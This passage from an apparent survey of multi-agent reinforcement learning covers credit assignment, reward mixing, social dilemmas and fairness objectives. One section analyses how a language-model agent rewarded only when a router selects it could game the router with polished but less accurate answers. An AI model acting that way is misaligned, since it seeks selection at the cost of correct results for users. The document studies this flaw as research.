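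A fair division isn't necessarily a good incentive, though. If C moves to X, all three do the same work, and each has a Shapley value of 21/3 = 7. C gets 7 in X and 6 in Y, so if it maximised its Shapley value it would choose X, and the group's total would fall by 3. C's value is higher in X because it includes the orders in which C joins before A or B, which credit C with what it would have produced with fewer agents in the field.

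The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Three agents form 8 possible sets, counting the empty one, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) points out that when results vary by chance, each set needs several simulated episodes. At 100 episodes per set, ten agents would need 102,400.

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) avoids these simulations by using a trained critic to estimate the result when some agents take default actions. It also uses a random sample of sets at each step, so the amount of computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of agents. The method beat existing ones on StarCraft tasks, especially the harder ones. Because it bases an agent's credit partly on what the agent would add if some teammates took default actions, it could make the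 same mistake as C in the two fields, though the StarCraft results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem there.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating Shapley credit for teams of language models by replaying conversations. In its example, a team has a planner, an agent that queries a database, and an analyst. To find out what the team would have achieved without the planner, the method would replay the original conversation up to the planner's first message, replace the planner's messages with a fixed substitute, and have the other two agents write theirs again. An agent that makes the team worse gets negative credit.

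They have not tested the proposal, and one of the benefits they expect seems doubtful. They write that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. But suppose either of two agents could earn the full score of 1 alone. Each adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so on average each gets a credit of one half. A difference reward would give both 0.

### Language models that compete to answer

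*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 works on training teams of language models and related subjects. Of these, 23 assign credit to whole agents and only two to single messages. One of those two works estimates what would have happened without the message.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives the clearest account of what such credit can achieve. In its main setting, several language models each answer a question, and a program called a router picks one answer. The team earns a reward for that answer alone. A designer can give this reward to every agent or only to the one whose answer the router picked.

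Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's the other 20%, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is the team's average reward minus the average reward agent 2 would earn alone.

| Who is right | Average shared reward | Average pay to agent 1 if only the selected agent earns | Agent 1's contribution | Reward that agent 1 takes from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
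| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's pay equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. When both are right, the team doesn't need agent 1, yet agent 1 earns 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that training only the selected agent therefore improves each agent's expected earnings from being selected, which can differ from the team's result.

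An agent could exploit this by writing less accurate answers that the router is more likely to pick. Suppose that agent 2 is always right. Agent 1 can write plain answers, which are right 60% of the time and picked 50% of the time, or polished ones, which are right 50% of the time and picked 80% of the time. Polishing raises agent 1's average reward from 0.30 to 0.40 but lowers the team's accuracy from 80% to 60%. If the router ignored the content of the answers, agent 1 could not affect how often it was chosen, and the bias would disappear.

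Ben-Gal and Tong then consider signals that subtract from the shared reward a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. The kind of training they use makes each answer more likely in proportion to the signal that follows it. If every answer had the same signal, these adjustments would cancel on average, because an agent can't make all its answers more likely at once. The subtracted quantity cancels in the same way, so it doesn't change the average direction of learning. A contribution signal of this kind can therefore help only by reducing noise.

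This also explains when Shapley credit is safe. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an agent's contribution to any set of teammates keeps the right direction if the calculation assumes that the missing agents act as they usually do. If the calculation deletes them instead, this is guaranteed only for the agent's contribution to the full team. In the two fields, C went wrong because the calculation deleted A and B.

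An estimate of an agent's contribution can be noisier than the shared reward it replaces. When three agents worked with a router that had learned which answers to prefer, one such estimate was almost twice as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15 times as noisy at the end. This estimate divides by the probability that the router picks an answer, and these probabilities became very small as the router grew more confident. A version without that division had 20 to 34% less noise than the shared reward, but it didn't train the agents any better. Over seven runs, the shared reward raised the agents' accuracy on school mathematics problems by 4.6 percentage points, while the two contribution estimates raised it by 3.3 and 3.4. These differences could be due to chance.

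### The trial with nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong expected a larger benefit in larger teams. If a router picks among nine answers at random, the shared reward reflects a given agent's answer only one time in nine. Before training, they measured the noise of a contribution signal that estimates what the team would lose without the agent. For one of the two roles they trained, this signal's noise was 41% of the shared reward's noise with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine. A simple calculation that assumes independent results gives 33%, 17% and 11%.

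They then trained 21 teams of nine small language models. Three members of each team did no learning. The other six were two agents, each copied three times. An agent's three copies started out identical and saw the same problems and rewards, but each learned from a different signal: the shared reward, only the rewards for its own selected answers, or the contribution signal. Comparing copies within a team removes much of the luck that affects the whole team.

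The main test used 15 teams at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The table shows the average change in accuracy on new problems, in percentage points. A copy counted as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than 5 points below where it started.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Only when selected | Contribution signal | Collapsed copies (out of 10 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
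| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1, 0 |

The copy with the contribution signal did better than the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.000075). The shared reward worked best at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the contribution signal at twice that rate. This fits the theory, since a learner with less noise can take larger steps without becoming unstable. With each signal at its best rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more, although the 95% interval is wide, from 0.1 to 20.

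The trial gives much weaker support for calculating contributions over simply rewarding each agent for its own selected answers. The contribution signal did better in 21 of 30 comparisons, which is not conclusive (p = 0.071), and did worse at the middle learning rate. The random router also made the simpler rule unbiased, because no agent could influence how often it was selected. The rule would have the bias shown above with a router that reads the answers, but the trial didn't test this.

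The agents in these teams didn't interact either, so the trial is about noise rather than learning to cooperate. Ben-Gal and Tong also warn that their results apply to a plain form of training. The popular method GRPO rescales the rewards before each update, which made the quieter signal for three agents almost twice as noisy as the shared reward.

### When the shared reward is enough

Some of the best results on standard tests came from agents that received no individual credit. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. In the independent version, each agent learns from its own observations and the team's reward. They compared this version with QMix, which splits the team's value between agents more flexibly than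 the sum used by Sunehag and colleagues.

Independent PPO matched or beat QMix's median win rate on 21 of 23 StarCraft maps and was slightly behind on the other two. On one hard map, it won 84% of games, while QMix won 9%. In a football exercise with an easy counter-attack, PPO with a reward summed over all the players scored in 88% of attempts, compared with 16% for QMix.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic about noise, because several features of the tests offset the noise. On all these StarCraft maps, the agents share one network, so a battle with ten agents gives that network ten agents' worth of experience. This can roughly make up for the tenfold variance, and it helps to prevent lazy agents, as it did in Fetch. PPO also subtracts a prediction of the team's reward, which removes the part of the noise that comes from some situations being easier than others. Finally, simulated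 battles are easy to run, so the agents could train for up to ten million steps, and enough experience can average out the noise.

The independent version did less well in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players it averaged 24.0 points, slightly more than the two established methods that Yu and colleagues tested. With five players it averaged 20.8, while the better of those methods averaged 22.1. The best five-player average, 23.0, came from another version of PPO, which used information about the whole game to predict the team's reward during training. This version also learned from only the shared reward, so the team did well without individual credit.

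Individual credit is therefore most promising in large groups of agents that don't share a network and whose experience is hard to gather. Teams of language models often fit this description, because every trial requires generating long texts. In small teams whose experience is plentiful and easy to gather, a well-tuned learner may gain nothing from individual credit.

### Credit without self-interest

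A difference reward is an individual incentive because it depends on the agent's own contribution, but it doesn't set the agent's interests against the group's. Wolpert and colleagues call a reward "factored" if a change in one agent's action always moves that agent's reward and the group's result in the same direction. Difference rewards meet this condition, but equal shares of a field and rewards for being selected by a router that reads the answers do not. A weight μ below 1 also fails to meet it whenever an agent can gain something by causing others a larger loss.

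For the same reason, better credit assignment can't solve problems that come from the group's objective. In the earlier job swap, A's difference reward is 6 if it stays and 4 if it alone goes back to its own job, so it stays, just as it did at μ = 1. An agent with a difference reward will also keep giving to exploiters and put aside its own goal for any request worth more to the group.

Rewarding agents for their own results can change these choices. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated social dilemmas, uses such individual rewards to train selfish agents and a common reward to train cooperative ones. Rewards that mix the two fall in between. An individual reward can also speed up learning, because it contains little noise from the other agents. Bagnell and Ng simulated a ring of computers in which a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbour had failed, and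 each agent decided when to reboot its own machine. Agents learned much faster from their own machine's reward alone than from the total, but learning from their own reward did not guarantee that they would find the best plan for the whole network.

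## Mixing an agent's own reward with the group's reward

An agent learns quickly from its own reward but takes no account of the other agents, while a shared reward covers everyone but is noisy. A designer can combine the two by training each agent on its own reward plus a fraction μ of everyone else's:

R_i = r_i + μ × (sum of the others' rewards)

This μ is the same weight on others as before, applied now to a training signal, so μ = 1 gives the shared reward.

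Suppose again that there are ten agents, whose rewards vary independently with variance σ². The mixture weights each of the other nine rewards by μ, so its variance is (1 + 9μ²)σ². This is 10σ² at μ = 1 and 1.81σ² at μ = 0.3. However, at μ = 0.3 the agent ignores 70% of its effect on others.

Lowering μ reduces the noise in the mixed reward, which makes an action's effect on the agent's own reward easier to detect, but it makes an effect on the others' reward harder to detect. Suppose, as before, that σ = 1 and that an agent must detect an effect of 0.5 at two standard errors. If an action raises the agent's own reward by 0.5, the agent needs 32(1 + 9μ²) trials. If the action raises the others' combined reward by 0.5, the mixture rises by only 0.5μ, and the agent needs 32(1 + 9μ²)/μ² trials.

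| μ | Variance of the signal | Trials to detect a gain for itself | Trials to detect a gain for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 32 | Never detects it |
| 0.1 | 1.09σ² | 35 | 3,488 |
| 0.3 | 1.81σ² | 58 | 644 |
| 0.5 | 3.25σ² | 104 | 416 |
| 1 | 10σ² | 320 | 320 |

Lowering μ from 1 to 0.3 lets the agent learn its own job more than five times as fast but doubles the time it takes to learn how to help. A mixture should therefore work best when the group mainly struggles to learn tasks that reward whoever does them.

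### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, mix rewards through an exchange. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it receives

s × r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

The exchange redistributes rewards without changing their total. Dividing the second weight by the first gives μ = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). In a group of seven, an agent that keeps only 29% of its own reward receives 12% of each neighbour's. Its own reward still counts about two and a half times as much as any other agent's, so μ is 0.4.

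The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while each still does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. In the gift game, giving lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. If agents keep a share s of their own reward, a giver loses s and gets back 3(1 − s), so giving is better for it when s is below 0.75. This condition is stricter than the one for the selfishness level, which requires only that one best plan be stable.

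A game with thousands of steps has too many strategies to list and compare, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents. They first train selfish agents, beginning with a single player and adding the others one at a time. Then they lower s in stages and continue training the same agents at each stage. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish habits. If they abandon those habits at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome there. After five repetitions, the researchers find the s with the highest average total. Their estimate is the largest s whose average is not significantly worse than that, using a threshold of p = 0.1.

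In Commons Harvest, one of the three games tested, seven agents pick apples from patches that never recover once somebody takes the last apple. Without any reward exchange, groups of up to four harvested sustainably, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. The total for seven agents was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, the best value, so the self-interest level lies between 0.29 and 0.33.

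In Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns no reward. The total rose from 3,646 at s = 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, so the level is between 0.25 and 0.29. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full-time, and its only reward was its share of the others' apples. In terms of weights, the agents needed a μ between 1/3 and 2/5 in Commons Harvest and between 2/5 and 1/2 in Clean Up.

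The figure for Clean Up depends on the significance threshold. The difference between 4,173 and 4,613 has a p-value of 0.06, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would have put the level at 0.29. More repetitions would tend to lower the estimates, because smaller differences would become significant. The "best outcome" is also only the best that these learners found. In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected more apples than seven cooperating agents combined. As Willis and colleagues point out, all seven would gain if six of them stood in an empty corner and shared in what the seventh picked.

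Exchange did not raise the total in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom is worth 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one is worth 2, split among all five agents. Eating either kind makes more of it grow. A selfish agent therefore benefits from eating green mushrooms, since it gets a share when others eat the new ones. Selfish agents that learned while the group was growing discovered this, but those that started in a full group ate almost only red mushrooms. Selfish agents can thus do poorly because they fail to learn, even when their interests don't conflict.

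To check their estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new agents that had only practised alone. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, these agents did best at the self-interest level, ahead of agents that shared all rewards equally. Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than the self-interest level also ended up cooperating, but more slowly. They suggest that keeping a larger individual reward makes credit assignment easier and laziness less likely.

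### Nine games and five mixtures

Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange more widely in *SocialJax*, training agents at five fixed values of μ in nine games. They then looked for the smallest μ that gave at least 95% of the best return. The table shows the average returns.

| Game | μ = 0 | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.75 | μ = 1 | Smallest μ within 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
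| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |
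| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |

Selfish agents did worst in every game. The shared reward did best in five games and an intermediate mixture did best in four, but the mixture was far ahead only in Clean Up, where its return was 84% higher. Clean Up results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at μ = 0.5 and 90 at μ = 1. The mixture's advantage was 15% in Prisoner's Dilemma, 4% in Mushrooms and 2% in Coop Mining, where several agents must work together to mine gold.

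Mixing reduced the agents' reward the most in Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when its owner gives it away. Even at μ = 0.75, agents earned about a third less than with the shared reward. This fits the calculation for ten agents, because they have to learn an action that benefits someone else.

The result for Harvest: Open seems to conflict with the weight of about 0.4 that Willis and colleagues found sufficient in Commons Harvest. The two studies used different tests, which explains some of the difference. At μ = 0.75, agents in Harvest: Open earned 393, or 94% of the best return, just short of the 95% threshold. The shortfall of 27 is smaller than the standard deviation of 35 at μ = 1, so 0.75 might have been sufficient under a significance test. But at μ = 0.5 the return was only 283, so some disagreement remains, perhaps because the games have different layouts.

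Exchange also helped in SocialJax's Mushrooms but not in Externality Mushrooms, where the selfish agents had already learned to eat green mushrooms while their group was growing. Part of the gain in SocialJax may come from making up for the selfish agents' poor learning.

### Why sharing everything does badly in Clean Up

Earlier experiments help to explain why a mixture does so well in Clean Up. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided six agents into three pairs and gave each agent the reward

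ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its pair's average) + ω × (the average of all six)

An agent's three reward weights add up to 1 and together form its "credo". Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward (ψ) and 0.8 on the whole group's (ω) averaged 305.5 apples per episode, 33% more than the 230.3 averaged by agents that shared all their rewards.

A credo of 20% self and 80% system is more selfish than it sounds, because the system average includes the agent's own reward. That reward has a total weight of 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33, and each other agent's has 0.8/6 = 0.13, so μ is 0.4. The best value in both later studies of Clean Up was close to this, at 0.5. Radke and colleagues changed the weights in steps of 0.2, so without pairs they tested nothing between μ = 0.4 and μ = 1.

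In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked over 700 apples each. With the mixture, two cleaned and four picked about 600 each. The second arrangement would average 400 apples per agent, well above the reported 305.5, so some of the eight runs probably divided the work less well.

The agents with a shared reward were thus doing plenty of work for the group, but too few of them were picking apples. Measurements in SocialJax are consistent with this. Agents with a shared reward cleaned about 110 patches of river and agents with the best mixture about 107, but the agents with the mixture collected almost twice as many apples. Picking benefits the picker directly, so a lower μ makes it easier to learn. Under full sharing, a cleaner already receives a sixth of every apple, so the few extra apples from its first attempts at picking are hard to detect in its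 reward.

*Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, a follow-up by Radke and Tilbury (2023), suggests that the surplus cleaners failed to learn a better division of work, rather than being stuck in a bad equilibrium like the two agents who did each other's jobs. With full sharing, its agents settled on three cleaners and three pickers and averaged 264 apples, compared with 230 with four cleaners in the first study. One cleaner could therefore have raised the total by switching to picking while the others kept their roles. The comparison is rough, though, because the second study used newer learning software and trained for longer.

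Sharing reward only within pairs worked nearly as well as the best mixture. Agents with 20% of their weight on themselves and 80% on their pair averaged 299.4, or 30% more than under full sharing. Each agent's reward signal included only its own and its partner's results, not those of the other four agents. Two of the three pairs typically divided the work into one cleaner and one picker, and the third pair only picked. When the weight on the pair fell to 60%, only one pair divided the work fully, and the average dropped to 249.8.

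Radke and colleagues also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. Agents with full reward sharing learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result, so no mixture could do better. This game has only two actions and no separate roles to fill. A mixture therefore outperformed full sharing in one of the two games, where agents had to divide up the work.

Radke and Tilbury gave each agent a second learner that could change the weights on the agent's own reward and the group's reward in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes. All six agents started with full sharing and ended with an average of 320 apples, 21% more than agents that kept sharing everything. In the run the paper describes in detail, one cleaner became a picker halfway through, leaving four pickers and two cleaners.

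This spares the designer from guessing the weights, but the evidence comes from only four runs. The second learner is also trained to increase its own agent's reward, which a picker can do by keeping more of its apples. The method doesn't ensure that the weights will settle where the group does best, though the rewards remained fairly equal in this experiment.

### Giving agents different degrees of concern

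All the agents in a fixed mixture have the same weights, which may make it harder for them to take on different roles. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different attitudes using social value orientation, a measure from psychology. It expresses the split between an agent's reward and the others' average reward as an angle:

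angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and receives its own reward minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the actual angle and the target. An agent with a target of 75° avoids the penalty when the others get, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does.

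A target angle differs from a weight μ because the penalty depends on how the agents divide the rewards, not on how large the rewards are. An agent with a target of 45° receives no penalty whether everyone has one apple or a hundred. Populations in which every agent had this target earned almost nothing in Clean Up.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each game. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table compares the best population of each kind in Clean Up and in HarvestPatch, another game about overharvesting apples. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

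| Population | Total return, HarvestPatch | Equality | Total return, Clean Up | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, all at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned more in HarvestPatch, while the mixed population earned more than three times as much in Clean Up. In the uniform populations, most agents worked for the others, and a few specialised in collecting the rewards. These agents have much the same problem as the selfless fire chiefs who never asked for a bulldozer, because each agent loses something when it receives a reward. In a mixed population that performed well, the agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, so the differences in attitude helped to divide the work.

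However, the comparison changes both the average target and the variety of targets. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at that angle. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets significantly raised the median agent's return in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but had no such effect in Clean Up. The success in Clean Up might therefore come from the lower average rather than the variety. Results from Guo and colleagues count somewhat against this, since their uniform groups in Clean Up earned less at 67.5° (1,060) than at 90° (1,411), but they didn't test 75° either.

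### Private preferences about a shared task

The individual part of a reward need not come from the agent's share of the group's results. Musicians in an ensemble all want the audience to enjoy the concert, but each also has personal tastes. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents of this kind, with the reward

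α × (task reward) + (1 − α) × (reward for acting as the agent prefers)

Here α = 1 means that only the task reward counts. A plan that is best for the task can still be an equilibrium at a lower α. For example, if leaving the plan would gain an agent 2 by its own preference and reduce the task reward by 3, the agent stays as long as 3α > 2(1 − α), or α > 0.4.

In Durugkar and colleagues' first experiment, four predators tried to surround a prey on a small grid. The team received a reward of 1 for catching it or −1 if time ran out, and nothing before then. The best mixture gave the task a weight of 0.09 to 0.35, depending on the predator. With these weights, the predators caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, which the researchers call more than twice as good as their strongest baseline. In the second experiment, four agents each played a note to form valid chords together. The best weights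 on the task ranged from 0.49 to 0.98, and agents using them scored more than three times as high as agents rewarded only for the task.

These gains are weak evidence that self-interest helps, because the agents also learned how to do the task from their preferences. Three of the four preferred behaviours for predators were established methods of catching the prey. The agents began by imitating their preferred behaviour, and they received the reward for following it at every step, long before the team's reward. This can't fully explain the gains, though, since even agents that preferred random moves did better with an intermediate mixture than with the task reward alone. The random moves may have made them try more options.

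Part of the gains may also be due to luck. Durugkar and colleagues picked the best mixture after 34 trial runs with the predators and 29 with the chords, and the highest score among many noisy runs tends to be too high.

### Starting selfish and ending shared

If an individual reward mainly helps agents to learn basic skills, a designer can reduce it once they have those skills. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called team spirit, written τ. If an agent earns ρ_i, it receives

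(1 − τ) × ρ_i + τ × (the team's average)

The team's average includes the agent's own earnings, so τ is not the same as μ. With five agents, μ = τ/(5 − 4τ), which is 0.08 at τ = 0.3, 0.44 at τ = 0.8 and 1 at τ = 1.

The designers started training at τ = 0.3, where the agents were almost selfish, and later raised τ to 1, so that each agent would learn to move and fight before it had to work out which of five players had caused a good result. The table of trials supports this order, because a low μ speeds up learning about an agent's own reward and a high μ speeds up learning how to help.

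Berner and colleagues tested the early part of this schedule with separate runs at different values of τ. They rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted player scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Up to a rating of about 125, agents learned fastest at τ = 0. At ratings of 150 and 175, they learned fastest at τ = 0.5. Berner and colleagues did not test higher ratings and only hypothesized that τ = 1 would be best later on.

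A second full training run casts some doubt on the need for the last step. In this run, τ rose from 0.3 to 0.8 starting on day 13. The plan was to raise it to 1 eventually, but the agents matched the original team's championship-level skill before that, when each still counted a teammate's reward at less than half the value of its own.

The same run may also show individual rewards adding noise. The agents got worse when they could buy the Divine Rapier, a costly weapon that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by anyone. In the original training, the designers had introduced it only after raising τ to 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the weapon made rewards more variable. If it passes from one teammate to another, one agent may earn less and the other more. These changes tend to cancel in the team's average, which makes the shared signal less noisy than the calculation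 for independent rewards suggests.

### A temporary aid or part of the final objective

If W measures what the designer wants, then a mixture beating the shared reward is evidence about learning. The best plan is an equilibrium at μ = 1, so agents with a shared reward could in principle have done at least as well. The clearest test of whether agents still need the individual reward after training would be to take agents that learned with a mixture, switch half of them to the shared reward, and compare the two groups.

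The procedure of Willis and colleagues comes close to this, because the same agents kept learning as their rewards became more shared. In Clean Up, the average total was 4,613 at μ = 0.5, then 4,289 at μ = 0.6 and 4,313 at μ = 0.75. In Commons Harvest, it was 540 at μ = 0.4, then 510 at μ = 0.5 and 524 at μ = 0.6. None of these falls was statistically significant. Once the agents had learned to cooperate, further sharing made little difference, as one would expect if they no longer needed the individual part. In Clean Up, however, one of the five runs became unstable when the agents kept very little of their own reward, so removing the individual part has some risk.

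Another approach leaves the objective unchanged and brings each agent's own reward into the learning steps. In *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) change the agents' behaviour at each step in the direction that raises the group's total reward fastest, then add an adjustment of size λ that includes the direction that raises each agent's own reward. In their two-player example, learning from the total alone reached the highest total, but one player's reward rose and fell sharply along the way. With the adjustment, the total was also high, and that player's reward stayed high throughout.

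Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, close to a stable optimum of the group's total reward, the right sign of λ pulls the agents towards that optimum. But even there, an agent can often still gain at the others' expense, so the individual part of its adjustment is not zero. With a constant λ, the agents would keep drifting slightly away from the optimum. They would come to rest there only if λ shrank to zero, which would again make the individual part temporary.

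A designer can keep the individual part of the reward permanently without lowering the group's reward if the game's best plan remains stable at the chosen μ. In Gift Refinement, keeping it would lower the group's reward substantially, so the designer would have to phase it out. Guo and colleagues kept μ fixed during training, so their results don't show whether agents that began with a mixed reward in that game and ended with the shared reward would earn more than 505.

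Phasing out the individual part should be safe even if it was added to keep agents out of a bad equilibrium. In the job swap, a μ below 2/3 leads both agents back to their own jobs. The designer can then raise μ to 1, and neither agent will have a reason to leave. The individual part becomes useful again if the group loses its good arrangement and has to find one again, for example because new agents join or the jobs change.

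## Group objectives that protect every member

A group can earn a high total while some of its members earn nothing. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) observed this in the Clean Up game. They trained five agents, each on its own reward plus μ times everyone else's, and searched over values of μ from 0 to 2 along with other learning settings. Sharing rewards raised the total, and the best μ was 0.85, which weights others' rewards almost as heavily as an agent's own. But the search found no solution worth more than 20 points in which every agent's return was above zero.

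Agents earn rewards only for picking apples, and they can't pick while cleaning the river. Suppose two agents clean all day and the other three pick 100 apples each, for a total of 300. If all five took turns, they would lose time walking between the river and the trees, and might pick 58 each, or 290 in total. At μ = 1, a cleaner values a picker's apple as much as its own, so it has no reason to take turns when doing so lowers the total.

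In Harvest, where agents must avoid stripping the trees, Jaques and colleagues noticed that the total could be high because one agent had never learned to pick apples, which left more for the other four. They excluded such runs from their main results. They also reported the total multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. This coefficient measures inequality, and it is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. In the example above, the group with two permanent cleaners has a Gini coefficient of 0.4 and scores 180, while the group that takes turns scores 290.

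This score only measures a group after training. To change what the agents learn, a designer could have each agent put more weight on its own reward, as in reward mixing, or change the formula that they all maximise. Under a new formula, the agents still share one objective, and the best plan by that formula is an equilibrium for the same reason as before.

### The sum, the minimum and the logarithm

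Suppose the valley's three farms share a tractor that can work on one of two projects each day. The first is worth 1 each to A and B but nothing to C. The second is C's local goal, worth 1 to C and nothing to the others. (The numbers come from an example in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026).) If the tractor spends a share p of its days on the first project, A and B each average p a day and C averages 1 − p.

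The sum of the utilities is 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1. The lowest individual utility is highest at p = 1/2. The sum of the logarithms of the utilities is 2 ln p + ln(1 − p), which is highest when 2/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = 2/3.

| Formula | Days on the first project | u_A | u_B | u_C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
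| Minimum | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the sum objective gives C's goal no time. The logarithm objective protects C but reduces the total by a sixth, while the minimum objective reduces it by a quarter to protect C.

The logarithm protects C because it rises steeply when utility is low and flattens out as utility grows. A small gain of δ raises ln u by about δ/u, so it counts ten times as much for an agent with utility 1 as for an agent with utility 10. At p = 2/3, moving 1% of the days to C's project reduces A's and B's utility by 1.5% each and raises C's by 3%, so the total percentage gains and losses are equal. Maximising the sum of logarithms is called proportional fairness, because no change from the best plan can produce total percentage gains greater than the total percentage losses. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) write in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov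 games* that the idea was first applied to sharing capacity in telecommunications networks.

Maximizing the minimum utility can sacrifice far more total utility than maximizing the sum of logarithms. If C's project were worth only 0.1 to C, maximizing the minimum would put the tractor on that project for 91% of the days, leaving everyone with 0.09. Maximizing the sum of logarithms would still put the tractor there for a third of the days, because multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a constant doesn't change which plan has the highest sum. The agents' utilities therefore don't need a common unit, as they do in Harsanyi's sum.

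The logarithm needs a meaningful zero instead. If C also earned 1 a day from another source, the best p under either the logarithm or the minimum would be 1, and C's project would get no time. Both formulas protect an agent from being badly off, but they protect its local goals only to the extent that neglecting those goals would leave the agent badly off.

### Training agents on logarithms

Xu and colleagues combine the logarithm with a weight on others. Agent i maximises

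ln V_i + μ × (sum of the others' ln V_j)

where V_i is the return that agent i can expect from the start of an episode. At μ = 1, every agent maximises the same sum of logarithms.

They first worked out how much concern for others makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in two-player games. In the gift game, where giving up 1 gains the other agent 3, the plain sum requires μ to be at least 1/3. Suppose each agent starts with 2, which keeps all the payoffs positive. Both have 4 if both give. If only one gives, the giver has 1 and the other has 5. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the required weight is

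μ = (ln 5 − ln 4) / (ln 4 − ln 1) = 0.16

An exploited partner is poor, so its loss counts for more and less concern is enough. If each agent starts with 10, the required weight rises to 0.28.

For longer games, Xu and colleagues changed the learning signal. A plain sum adds up every member's advantage, meaning how much better an action is for that member than its usual result. The new signal first divides each advantage by that member's expected return. Suppose a cleaner expects 2 apples and a picker expects 20. If the cleaner stops to pick one apple and the picker loses three as a result, the plain sum changes by 1 − 3 = −2, but the new signal is 1/2 − 3/20 = +0.35. The cleaner therefore learns to stop and pick, although the group loses two apples.

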